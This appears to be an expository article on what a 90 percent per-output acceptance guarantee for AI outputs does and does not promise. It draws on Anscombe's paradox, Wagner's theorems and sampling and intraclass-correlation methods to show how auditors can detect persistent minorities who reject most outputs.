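# Persistent dissenting minorities under 90 percent acceptance guarantees for AI outputs

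## What does a 90 percent acceptance bound say?

A 90 percent acceptance bound is a promise by a developer or auditor that at least 90 percent of stakeholders accept each output of an AI system. Stakeholders are the people whose acceptance or rejection counts toward the promise, such as users, patients, or residents of a town whose council runs the system. An output can be a single chatbot reply, a decision on a benefit claim, or a setting that governs everyone, such as how readily the system refuses requests. Because the bound applies to each output separately, it limits how many people dissent but not who they are. The same people may dissent nearly every time, forming a persistent minority, which is a set of stakeholders who each reject most outputs but are too few to break the bound.

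Suppose a table records how 100 stakeholders judge 100 outputs, with a row for each stakeholder, a column for each output, and "accept" or "reject" in each cell. The share of accepts in a column is that output's acceptance rate. The share of rejects in a row is that stakeholder's personal rejection rate. The 90 percent bound requires at least 90 accepts in every column and puts no condition on any row.

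The table simplifies in two ways. Each cell records whether a person accepts or rejects a reply but not how strongly they feel, so a reply that mildly irritates one person and seriously harms another gets two equal rejections. The table also assumes that everyone judges every reply, whereas most chatbot users never see the replies other people get. For those replies, the cell represents what the person would answer if an auditor asked.

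### Why not require everyone?

Some deployments aim for unanimity, which would leave no dissenting minority. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) models high-stakes releases in which each stakeholder has a minimum standard, answers only yes or no to a proposal, and can block it by answering no. Unanimity quickly becomes difficult to reach as the number of people grows. If each of 100 people independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting an output, all 100 accept it only about 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

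Sometimes no output suits everyone. In the smallest example from Choo and colleagues, a developer can split cases between two options. One stakeholder wants at least 60 percent of cases to go to the first option, and the other wants at least 60 percent to go to the second. No split satisfies both, because the shares would have to add up to at least 120 percent.

*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives a more realistic case. A chatbot has two versions. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2 percent of risky prompts and refuses 12 percent of harmless requests, while the lenient version's rates are 1 percent and 2 percent. A safety team tolerates harmful replies to at most 0.5 percent of risky prompts, and a hospital tolerates refusals of at most 9 percent of harmless requests. Neither version satisfies both, but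 randomly sending two thirds of conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one does, with rates of about 0.47 percent and 8.7 percent. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3 percent, at least 87.5 percent of conversations must go to the strict version. The hospital accepts at most 70 percent, so no mixture satisfies all three.

The numbers are invented, but the conflict is easy to reproduce. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives another example, in which one requirement is that at least 75 percent of conversations go to the cautious version and the other allows at most seven twelfths, about 58 percent. Requirements can also conflict when versions aren't mixed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a stakeholder's approval of an AI system as a set of minimum requirements, such as sufficiently low bias in a filter for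 job applications, and different stakeholders' minimums can conflict.

When nothing passes, Choo and colleagues treat the result as information about the menu, and advise the developer to add mitigations or safer operating modes instead of hunting for a compromise that does not exist. That is sound advice when there is time to follow it. Teh and Goldberg reply in effect that the developer has to run something in the meantime, and that keeping the old system is one of the options on the menu. They therefore look for the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. Finding it is computationally hard in general, even for a developer who knows every requirement, but the exact answer can be found efficiently when there are only a handful of versions. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* gives the alternative of minimising how far the chosen mixture falls short of people's requirements.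 Where safety is at stake, Teh and Goldberg prefer to minimise the number of people who reject the mixture, because the total shortfall can be small even when many people each end up just below their own threshold.

A 90 percent bound also counts how many stakeholders accept an output, and it requires at least 90 percent of them to do so. That minimum can be impossible to meet too. If the safety team, the hospital and the regulator are the only three stakeholders, the best mixture satisfies two of them, or 67 percent. Relaxing unanimity to 90 percent helps a developer when a few people in a large population hold out, but not when the population is evenly split.

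### Three promises that sound alike

"Ninety percent acceptance" could be shorthand for any of these:

- **Per output:** for each output, at least 90 of the 100 stakeholders accept it. This is the acceptance bound.
- **On average:** the acceptance rates of the 100 outputs average at least 90 percent.
- **Per person:** at least 90 of the 100 stakeholders each accept at least 90 of the 100 outputs.

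The per-output promise implies the average promise, since numbers that are all at least 90 cannot average less than 90. This is the only implication among the three promises, as a few made-up tables show.

| Pattern of rejections | Lowest acceptance rate of any output | Average acceptance rate | People who accept at least 90 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts 90 outputs and rejects the other 10 | 0% | 90% | 100 |
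| 50 people reject 20 outputs each, spread so that every output gets 10 rejections; the other 50 reject nothing | 90% | 90% | 50 |
| 90 people reject the same 10 outputs; the other 10 people reject everything | 0% | 81% | 90 |

In the top row, everyone does reasonably well and the average looks fine, yet nobody accepts ten of the outputs. In the middle row, the system meets the acceptance bound exactly, but half of the stakeholders reject a fifth of what they get. In the bottom row, the per-person promise holds and the other two fail.

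A satisfaction survey that asks random users about random outputs estimates only the average acceptance rate. A developer who gets 90 percent on such a survey has not shown that at least 90 percent of users accept each output, or that each user accepts at least 90 percent of outputs.

### Checking one output

An auditor cannot usually ask every stakeholder about an output, but a fairly small sample goes a long way. Suppose that fewer than 90 percent of stakeholders accept the output. Then a stakeholder whom the auditor draws at random accepts it with probability below 0.9, and 29 independent draws all produce acceptances with probability below

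0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

If fewer than 90 percent of people would accept an output, an auditor who asks 29 people has less than a 5 percent chance of finding that all 29 accept it. Twenty-eight people would be slightly too few, since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052. Engineers use the same arithmetic to test whether an inspection method finds cracks in materials. *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability* describes the usual standard, 90/95, which requires 95 percent confidence that the method detects more than 90 percent of flaws. A NASA method for showing this requires 29 flawed specimens.

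The 95 percent means that the test passes fewer than 1 in 20 of the outputs that fall short of the mark. An output that passed does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested outputs were bad.

The test also often fails good outputs. An output that 95 percent of stakeholders accept passes only about 23 percent of the time, and one that 99 percent accept fails about one time in four. An auditor can allow one rejection at the same confidence by asking 46 people instead of 29.

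The bound depends on how the auditor samples. Every stakeholder must have the same chance of selection, and the draws must be independent, so 29 colleagues from one office would not qualify. Everyone drawn must respond, and do so honestly; if dissenters ignore the survey more often than others do, the result overstates acceptance. The auditor must also choose the output and the sample size beforehand, and must not start again with new people after a rejection.

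The size of the population hardly matters unless the population is small. If there are only 100 stakeholders and the auditor never asks anyone twice, 23 acceptances out of 23 are enough.

The assumption a developer is most likely to violate is that stakeholders are chosen at random, since the same internal teams and large customers are always available. Teh and Goldberg study a developer choosing among mixtures of three or more versions. They prove that if the developer follows a fixed, non-random procedure that consults only K of n stakeholders, the chosen mixture can have n − K more rejections than the best one available, however many questions those K people answer. This is a worst case, and in their simulations it arose only in an example built to produce it. With 500 simulated stakeholders, consulting a random sample of 120 led to a mixture with, on average, fewer than 10 more rejections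 than the best one.

Their samples are larger than 29 because the 29-person test covers one output that the auditor fixed in advance, and a developer who searches through many mixtures for one that the sample likes will partly be fitting the sample.

A similar difficulty comes up when the promise covers many outputs. If 100 outputs all fall just short of 90 percent, on average four or five of them will pass the 29-person test by luck. To keep the chance of even one false pass below 5 percent, all 73 people asked about each output must accept it, which takes 7,300 answers in all. An auditor can also sample the new replies a chatbot produces all day, but a sample can only support a claim about most replies, while the bound applies to every reply.

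### How one developer words a similar aim

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Its discussion of which ethics a model should follow comes close to an acceptance bound. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues do not want to assume any one account of ethics, and where full neutrality between ethical positions is impossible or undesirable, they aim for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". In a passage on concentrations of power, they also ask whether most relevant stakeholders would be likely to endorse an action.

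Neither passage contains a number. "Wide swaths" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent, and "relevant" does not specify who counts. The aim also applies to the value judgments behind a model's behaviour, whereas an acceptance bound applies to each output.

The vagueness of "wide swaths" fits Askell and colleagues' general preference for cultivated judgment over strict rules. They mostly favor judgment because rules often fail to anticipate situations, but they grant that clear rules make violations easier to identify. Roughly the same tradeoff applies here, since an auditor can test a 90 percent bound with 29 phone calls but has no comparable way to test "wide swaths". They do use numbers for misuse, writing that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one in a thousand users, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Those numbers describe potential harm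 and have no bearing on how many people accept the answer.

*Claude's Constitution* dates from 21 January 2026. Anthropic calls it a living document and promises to keep the current version on its website. The company does not appear to have announced a successor by the end of November 2026, and the version online on 29 November opened with nearly the same preface as in January. Anthropic puts no figure on its aim, though another developer may have published a numerical bound.

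### Two tables that both meet the bound

Suppose a developer publishes a 90 percent acceptance bound and meets it exactly, so every output has an acceptance rate of 90 percent. The table of 100 people and 100 outputs could then look like either of the two below. To fit them on a page, each row stands for ten people and each column for ten outputs. "R" means all ten people reject all ten outputs, and a dot means they accept them all.

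In this table the rejections fall evenly:

| People | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 | 61–70 | 71–80 | 81–90 | 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | R | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 11–20 | · | R | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 21–30 | · | · | R | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 31–40 | · | · | · | R | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 41–50 | · | · | · | · | R | · | · | · | · | · |
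| 51–60 | · | · | · | · | · | R | · | · | · | · |
| 61–70 | · | · | · | · | · | · | R | · | · | · |
| 71–80 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | R | · | · |
| 81–90 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | R | · |
| 91–100 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | R |

In this one they all fall on the same ten people:

| People | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 | 61–70 | 71–80 | 81–90 | 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
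| 1–90 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 91–100 | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |

Both tables contain 1,000 rejections, ten for each output. In the table with evenly spread rejections, each person rejects 10 percent of the outputs. In the other, 90 people reject nothing and ten reject everything, which is the most people the bound allows to do so. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) makes the same criticism of approval thresholds in voting, which cannot distinguish scattered disapproval from that of a cohesive minority. Better sampling would not reveal the difference, because an auditor who asked all 100 people about all 100 outputs but published only the acceptance rate of each output would publish the same hundred figures for both tables.

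## How often can the same person lose?

The same person can lose every time. In a group of ten or more, an output that only one person rejects still has an acceptance rate of at least 90 percent, and the bound doesn't require the next rejection to come from someone else. In a group of nine or fewer, a 90 percent bound requires unanimity, because a single rejection lowers acceptance to 89 percent or less.

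A higher percentage only changes how large the population must be for one person to reject every output. A 99 percent bound allows this for one person in 100, and a 99.9 percent bound for one in 1,000. Someone who has rejected the first thousand outputs is also no more entitled to an acceptable next one.

So a 90 percent bound guarantees nothing to any particular stakeholder. It does limit how many people can be badly off at once.

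### Counting the rejections twice

Take n stakeholders and m outputs. Each output has at most 0.1n rejections, so there are at most 0.1nm rejections in all. Now count the same rejections person by person. Suppose that a share s of the stakeholders each reject more than a fraction t of the outputs. Between them, these sn people make more than sn × tm rejections, which cannot exceed the total:

s × t × n × m < 0.1 × n × m, and therefore s < 0.1/t.

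With t equal to one half, s is below 0.2, so fewer than 20 percent of people can reject more than half of the outputs. Other values of t work the same way:

| Fraction of outputs rejected | Share of people must be below | Most people possible, with 100 people and 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth | 100% | 90 |
| More than a quarter | 40% | 38 |
| More than half | 20% | 19 |
| More than three quarters | 13.3% | 13 |
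| More than nine tenths | 11.1% | 10 |

The numbers in the last column are slightly lower than the formula gives because people and rejections come in whole numbers. Someone who rejects more than a quarter of 100 outputs rejects at least 26, and the bound allows 1,000 rejections, which is enough for at most 38 such people.

The top row is the discouraging one because 90 of 100 people could each reject more than a tenth of the outputs they get, leaving only ten who are sure to accept at least 90.

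These limits are close to what can really happen. In the following example, 20 people judge three outputs:

| Stakeholder | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Personal rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dissenter | Reject | Reject | Accept | 67% |
| Second dissenter | Accept | Reject | Reject | 67% |
| Third dissenter | Reject | Accept | Reject | 67% |
| Each of the other 17 | Accept | Accept | Accept | 0% |
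| **Acceptance rate** | 90% | 90% | 90% | |

Three people out of 20, or 15 percent, reject most outputs. The ceiling is 20 percent, and larger versions of the same pattern come closer to it. With 500 people and 99 outputs, 99 people, or 19.8 percent, can each reject 50 outputs while at least 90 percent of people still accept each output.

If the number of stakeholders is a multiple of ten, the bound permits any set of personal rejection rates that averages 10 percent or less. One way to achieve such a set is to assign each person's rejections to consecutive outputs, starting where the previous person's ended and returning to the first output after the last. Nobody has more rejections than there are outputs, so nobody rejects the same output twice. The outputs' rejection counts differ by at most one and average no more than a tenth of the stakeholders. Since that tenth is a whole number, no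 output exceeds it. For example, five people in 100 could reject everything and ten more could reject half, as long as the other 85 reject nothing.

Apart from rounding, a promise about every output therefore protects individuals no better than a promise about the average, because both allow the same distributions of losses among people.

Under the bound, a person drawn at random can expect to reject at most 10 percent of outputs and has less than a 20 percent chance of rejecting most of them. The bound gives much less assurance to someone who already knows that their views are unusual.

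### Anscombe's paradox

Voting theorists reached this arithmetic through a puzzle about majority rule. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe pointed out in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976) that when a group settles each question by majority vote, most of its members can still be on the losing side of most questions. Plus Magazine's *Relationships* (2004) gives a household version of the standard five-voter example:

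| Voter | Decorate the house? | Tidy the garden? | Buy a TV? | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Bob | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Dell | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| Tracy | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |
| **Outcome** | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | No, 3 to 2 | |

Ali, Bob and Carla are a majority, yet each of them loses two votes out of three. If "yes" is replaced with "reject", they vote the same way as the three dissenters in the 20-person example, but with only two contented people in the group instead of 17.

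The counting argument for yes-or-no votes also applies to chatbot replies, because it depends only on how many times each person lost. The two settings differ in that someone who rejects a chatbot's reply might reject the opposite reply too, whereas anyone who loses a yes-or-no vote would have won if the decision had gone the other way.

Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, give a larger example with nine voters and seven topics. On each topic, at least five voters favour "yes", yet five of the nine disagree with an all-yes package on most topics. Fritsch and Wattenhofer then look for a package that at least half of the voters agree with on at least half of the topics, and that departs from the majority's view on as few topics as possible. They prove that some such package always follows the majority on more than half of the topics.

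In the household example, buying the TV against the majority's wishes is enough to raise the number of people who mostly win from two to four. Bob, Carla, Dell and Tracy each get their way on two questions out of three, but Ali now loses all three. Counting satisfied people instead of satisfied votes therefore doesn't prevent one person from losing every time either.

### Wagner's theorems

In the household, the winning side averages 60 percent of the voters. Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that if that average is at least three quarters, the people who lose on most issues cannot be a majority, so the paradox cannot occur.

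Wagner proved a general version in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984). For any two fractions α and β between 0 and 1, if the winning sides average at least 1 − αβ of the voters, then at most a share β of the voters lose on more than a fraction α of the proposals. Setting both fractions to one half gives the rule of three-fourths. Setting α to one half and β to one fifth gives an average of 90 percent and the 20 percent limit from the table above. The limit of 0.1/t is Wagner's theorem with αβ fixed at 0.1. Wagner also gave examples showing that the results are sharp.

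Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, suggest that the rule of three-fourths is one reason some constitutional amendments need a three-quarters majority. They offer no historical evidence, and the best-known example, the US requirement that three quarters of the states ratify an amendment, is almost two centuries older than the theorem. The rule would also be a weak reason for anyone worried about minorities, because a three-quarters average stops a majority of voters from losing most of the time but still allows a quarter of the voters to lose every time.

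Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also report Laffond and Lainé's theorem that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur, however narrow the majorities are, if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41 percent of the issues.

A condition like this can protect individuals when combined with a 90 percent bound. If someone rejects a fraction r of the outputs, they differ from the average other stakeholder on at least 0.9r of all outputs, because at least 90 percent of stakeholders accept each output. If no two people differ on more than 41 percent of outputs, r can be at most about 46 percent, so nobody rejects most outputs. But a developer can't promise that its users will resemble one another. The condition fails whenever one person rejects every output despite the bound, because that person differs from the others on at least 90 percent of outputs on average.

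### When some outputs matter more than others

The analysis so far treats every rejection as equal. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) extends the rule of three-fourths to voters who care about some issues more than others. Each voter has one unit of weight to divide among the issues, either in the same way as everyone else or as they choose.

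The proof again counts one total in two ways. Suppose more than half of the voters each lose on issues that carry more than half of their own weight. Each of these voters agrees with the outcomes on less than half a unit of weight, and everyone else agrees on at most one unit, so agreement averages less than three quarters of a unit per voter. Calculated issue by issue, this average is the weighted average majority, so the situation can't occur when that majority is three quarters or more. The same count extends the 0.1/t limit to weighted outputs. If people accept outputs carrying 90 percent of the total weight, fewer than 20 percent of them can lose on more than half of what matters to them.

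This doesn't carry over directly to an acceptance bound, because the 90 percent has to be a share of the weight and an acceptance bound is a share of people. Baharav and colleagues build a family of examples to prove a different point, and the one with 11 issues shows how far apart the two measures can be. It has 243 voters. Twelve want "yes" on everything, and the other 231 form 11 groups of 21, each of which wants "no" on a different issue and "yes" on the other ten. If every issue is decided "yes", each decision has the support of 222 voters, or 91 percent.

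But each of the 231 voters puts 11/21 of their weight, about 52 percent, on the single issue they lose. As a result, 95 percent of the voters lose on most of what matters to them, even though every outcome would pass a 90 percent bound. The average majority, weighted by how much voters care about each issue, is barely above 50 percent, so the theorem gives no protection.

Evenly spread rejections can therefore be worse than they look. If 100 people each reject ten outputs out of 100, and those ten are the only outputs each person cares about, everyone has a personal rejection rate of 10 percent but nobody gets anything they wanted. An auditor could ask people how much each output matters to them, but this makes the survey longer and gives people a reason to exaggerate.

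### What a stronger guarantee would take

The formula also works backwards. A developer who wants no more than a share s of people to reject more than a fraction t of outputs needs an acceptance rate of at least 1 − st. To keep the people who reject more than half of the outputs to 1 percent of the population, this comes to

1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995,

or 99.5 percent. For 5 percent of the population, the figure is 97.5 percent.

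A bound of 99.5 percent is harder to meet than one of 90 percent, and much harder to check. To verify it with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs 598 acceptances in a row instead of 29.

The figure is so high because it has to cover the worst arrangement of rejections. If different people reject different outputs, almost nobody may reject more than half of them even under a 90 percent bound. An auditor can measure how strongly rejections cluster on the same people, for example with the intraclass correlation, and this could take much less work than trying to meet a 99.5 percent bound.

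Another option is a per-person guarantee that 90 percent of people each accept at least 90 percent of outputs. The average acceptance rate could then be as low as 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), because the remaining 10 percent of people may accept nothing.

The acceptance rate has to be 99 percent to guarantee, on its own, that 90 percent of people accept at least 90 percent of outputs (s = t = 0.1).

The per-person promise helps people in the middle. Under the acceptance bound, 90 people in 100 could each reject 11 outputs, which the per-person promise rules out. But it doesn't help the worst-off tenth, who can reject everything under either promise. Helping them requires a promise that covers every person, or a separate promise from the developer to each group.

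### The cliff at 10 percent

So far we have treated the outputs as fixed and considered only who rejects them. A developer that takes the bound seriously would also withhold any output that fewer than 90 percent of stakeholders accept, which gives stakeholders some power over what it releases. A group that makes up more than 10 percent of stakeholders can block any output by rejecting it together, while a smaller group can do so only if enough others also reject it.

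*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* measures a group's veto power as the largest share of the options that a group of its size can block, however everyone else votes. Under a 90 percent threshold, a group of ten people in 100 has a veto power of zero, because an output passes if the other 90 accept it, even if all ten consider it intolerable. A group of 11 can block every option, because anything all 11 reject has an acceptance rate of at most 89 percent.

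A fixed 90 percent threshold has bad results whether a minority falls just short of blocking power or just reaches it. In a group of 100, ten people with a serious, shared objection get nothing, while 11 with a trivial one can halt the system. This is very different from rules voting theorists have designed, under which a group's blocking power grows in proportion to its size.

The power of the 11 is also limited because all of them have to reject the same output. A developer needs to persuade only one of them each time, and it can be a different one each time. Over 11 outputs, each member could accept once and reject the other ten. Every output would then have exactly ten rejections and meet the bound, yet all 11 people would have personal rejection rates of 91 percent. Slightly more than a tenth of the population can therefore each reject more than nine tenths of the outputs, as the 11.1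 percent limit allows.

Scattered dissent makes a group's blocking power rise more gradually with its size than the strict definition of veto power suggests. Suppose that ten people always vote together and that each of the other 90 independently rejects each output with a probability of 2 percent. The ten need only one outsider to join them to block an output, and at least one does so about 84 percent of the time. They would therefore block most of what they dislike, even though they have no veto power by the strict definition. A group of five would need six outsiders to join it, which happens only about 1 percent of the time, so it still has almost no power.

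A different threshold would only change the size at which a minority loses its protection. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* proves that threshold rules are the only ones that meet four conditions: the rule judges each option independently of the others, treats options alike if every voter rates them equally, ignores who the voters are, and never penalises an option for gaining an approval. Most people would want the last three. The first is probably the one to give up, because a persistent minority shows up only across many outputs.

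With a cliff, it also matters a great deal who counts as a stakeholder. Suppose 11 people in a population of 100 block an output that everyone else accepts. If the developer adds ten satisfied users, those 11 people become exactly 10 percent of the population of 110, and the same output passes without anyone changing their mind.

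## How can anyone tell whether the same people are rejecting?

An auditor can tell by asking the same people about more than one output. An audit that draws new people for each output cannot detect a persistent minority, no matter how many people it includes.

The opening section has two tables, one with evenly spread rejections and the other with every rejection coming from the same ten people. Suppose an auditor draws a new random sample of 29 people for each output and records their answers. Under either table, each person drawn has a 10 percent chance of rejecting the output, so the chance of getting any given number of rejections is the same. A larger sample would only measure the 10 percent more precisely.

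If the auditor keeps the same 29 people for all 100 outputs, the audit still takes 2,900 answers, but the two tables are easy to tell apart. With evenly spread rejections, each of the 29 rejects exactly ten outputs. In the other table, the panel will typically include about three people who reject everything, and at least one about 97 percent of the time. The drawback is that in the other 3 percent of cases, the panel has no dissenters and all 100 outputs look perfect.

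The auditor needs to know which answers came from the same person, but not who that person is, so it is enough for each person to use the same random code on every questionnaire. Linking answers can still be difficult when different organisations hold them. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study people whom several AI systems all fail, and note that privacy constraints can make it impossible to link one person's results across systems. They suggest comparing groups instead. An auditor can do this with a new sample each time and still see whether, for example, older people keep rejecting outputs more often than younger people.

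Group figures don't reveal a minority that cuts across the groups, though. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, Alice and Angelique belong to one group, and Bob and Bernardo to another. Two systems both fail Alice and Bob and serve the other two correctly. The groups look equally well served because each system fails half of each group, even though both systems fail the same two people.

### The two-output test

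Two answers per person are enough to measure how strongly rejections cluster in the same people. If someone rejects a fraction p of outputs and the auditor picks two outputs at random, that person rejects both with probability p². The share of all people who reject both is therefore the average of p².

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how widely people's rates spread around the average. If people reject 10 percent of outputs on average, the square of the average is 0.01. The variance is greatest when a tenth of people reject everything and the rest reject nothing, which makes it 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The intraclass correlation, r, is the actual variance as a fraction of this maximum. Therefore

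share who reject both = 0.01 + 0.09r.

At an average rejection rate of 10 percent, the share of people who reject both of two outputs depends on r, the correlation between the two rejections. This share is 1 percent when r is 0, 5.5 percent when r is 0.5, and 10 percent when r is 1. An auditor who finds that 4.6 percent of people reject both outputs can infer that r is 0.4. For any other average rejection rate m, the share is m² + m(1 − m)r.

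Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) illustrate the same reasoning with coins in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. If many coins are each flipped twice, and a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and half land one of each, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, since a mix of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. This works even though two flips give very little information about any single coin. Likewise, an auditor can estimate how strongly rejections cluster without being able to identify the people in the persistent minority.

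Each person should get their own random pair of outputs. In the table with evenly spread rejections, the same ten people reject outputs 1 and 2, so an auditor who used only that pair would find 10 percent rejecting both and conclude that r is 1. An auditor who used only outputs 1 and 11 would find nobody rejecting both and conclude that there is no clustering. With separate random pairs, the expected share of people rejecting both outputs is about 0.9 percent, slightly below the formula's 1 percent because nobody gets the same output twice.

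The test can detect strong clustering with a moderate sample. Suppose 200 people judge two outputs each, and the auditor reports clustering if six or more reject both. With a 10 percent rejection rate, the auditor would report clustering less than 2 percent of the time if r is 0, about half the time if r is 0.2, and about 97 percent of the time if r is 0.5. Detecting weaker clustering reliably takes more people or more outputs per person.

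Asking people twice makes the estimate of average acceptance slightly less precise than asking twice as many people once, because the second answer partly repeats the first. When r is 0.5, 400 answers from 200 people measure the average about as precisely as single answers from 267 people. That seems a small loss in exchange for information that single answers can't provide.

An auditor who gets r from statistical software should check which correlation the software reports. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* discusses this issue for medical trials, where r is the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes of two patients in the same cluster. Some packages instead report a correlation on a hidden continuous scale that the model assumes underlies those outcomes. That number is generally different, and the formula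 above doesn't work with it.

### From two outputs to ten

Rejecting two outputs doesn't make someone part of a persistent minority. Predicting how many people would reject ten in a row requires an assumption about how rejection rates vary from person to person.

A common choice is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each person rejects each output independently with a fixed probability p, so the number of outputs a person rejects follows a binomial distribution. The value of p varies from person to person according to a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The average of p is α/(α + β), and r equals 1/(1 + α + β). *Migraine day frequency in migraine prevention* applies the model to patients' migraine diaries, treating each 28-day cycle as 28 yes-or-no outcomes that are likely to be similar for the same patient.

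With 10 percent rejection and an r of 0.5, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. The chance that a randomly chosen person rejects the first output is 10 percent. Among people who have rejected k outputs in a row, the share who reject the next one is

(α + k)/(α + β + k).

This gives a 55 percent chance of rejecting the next output after one rejection, 70 percent after two in a row, and 91 percent after nine. The chance rises because people who reject nearly everything make up more of those still in the run, even though nobody's attitude changes. Multiplying the chances for all ten outputs, starting with 10 percent for the first, gives the share of people who reject all ten, about 1.3 percent.

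The same calculation for other values of r, still with 10 percent rejection, gives:

| Intraclass correlation | Reject both of two outputs | Reject all of ten outputs | Have a personal rejection rate above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even an r of 0.2 makes a run of ten rejections by the same person about four million times as likely as it would be if rejections were independent. But at that r, only 2.3 percent of people reject most outputs, far below the 20 percent maximum that a 90 percent acceptance guarantee allows.

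The model makes several assumptions that real audits could violate. It assumes that a person's rejection rate is the same for every output, but someone may reject every reply about religion and accept everything else. It treats a person's answers as independent given their rate, which would be wrong for a user who gets irritated by one bad reply and then rejects everything. It also assumes that rejection rates follow a beta distribution, which might fit poorly if most people never reject anything and a few reject everything. *A new regression model for overdispersed binomial data accounting for outliers* extends the beta-binomial to handle outliers and excess zeros, which here would be people with no rejections.

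The shape of the curve matters a lot for long runs. Here are two made-up populations with 10 percent rejection and an r of 0.5:

- One person in 19 rejects everything, and everyone else rejects 5 percent of outputs. About 5.3 percent of people reject ten outputs in a row.
- Two people in 11 reject 55 percent of outputs, and everyone else accepts everything. About 0.05 percent of people reject ten in a row.

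Both populations give 5.5 percent on the two-output test, and the beta-binomial prediction of 1.3 percent is wrong for both. So the test can show that rejections cluster, but it can't distinguish a small group that rejects everything from a larger one that rejects slightly more than half of the outputs. To tell them apart, the auditor has to ask each person about more than two outputs.

Tian and colleagues show that with t yes-or-no answers per person, the data contain information only about the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵗ. One answer gives only the average of p, which is why fresh samples fail, and a second adds the spread. Tian and colleagues also prove that, whatever method the auditor uses, there is some population for which the estimated distribution of personal rates will be off by more than 1/(4t) on average. This error is the average distance people's rates would have to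 move to turn the estimate into the truth. The bound is 12.5 percentage points with two answers per person, however many people take part, and 2.5 points with ten.

Using each person's observed share of rejections as their rate exaggerates the differences between people when each has given few answers. Someone who rejects one of two outputs may not reject half of all outputs. With t answers per person and enough people, a method from Tian and colleagues has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/√t. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that maximum likelihood, a standard technique that picks the distribution under which the observed answers are most probable, also achieves this when there are many people with few answers each. Neither method requires a beta curve, but both treat each person's answers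 as independent.

### Measuring failure everywhere

Research on AI systems more often uses a ratio than r. Bommasani and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every system a person deals with fails them. They divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems failed people independently, which is the product of the systems' individual failure rates. A ratio of 1 means systemic failure is as common as expected by chance. In the example with Alice and Bob, half of the people experience systemic failure and the rate expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the ratio is 2.

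An auditor can use the same ratio for an acceptance bound by replacing systems with outputs and failures with rejections. For two outputs that are each rejected by 10 percent of people, the ratio is (0.01 + 0.09r)/0.01, or 1 + 9r, so a ratio of 2 corresponds to an r of only 0.11. In the example with Alice and Bob, where each system fails half of the people, a ratio of 2 is the highest possible and corresponds to an r of 1.

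Bommasani and colleagues chose a ratio so that they could compare systems with different failure rates, but its maximum still depends heavily on those rates. They considered the ordinary correlation, r, but preferred the ratio for its simplicity. I think r seems the better choice for comparing audits. The ratio also ignores anyone who rejects nine outputs out of ten. Ignoring them makes sense for job applications, where one offer may be all a person needs, but someone who accepts only one chatbot reply in ten is still badly served.

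*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for commercial AI services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using three services for each of 11 datasets. On DIGIT, a dataset of spoken commands, the services had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent, nearly five times as many.

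On FLUENT, another speech dataset, the three services had error rates of only 1.9, 2.5 and 8.1 percent, and all three failed together on 1 percent of recordings, roughly 260 times the chance rate. Joint failures are about 13 times as common on DIGIT, even though the ratio to chance is far lower there. An auditor who reports the ratio should therefore also report the observed rate.

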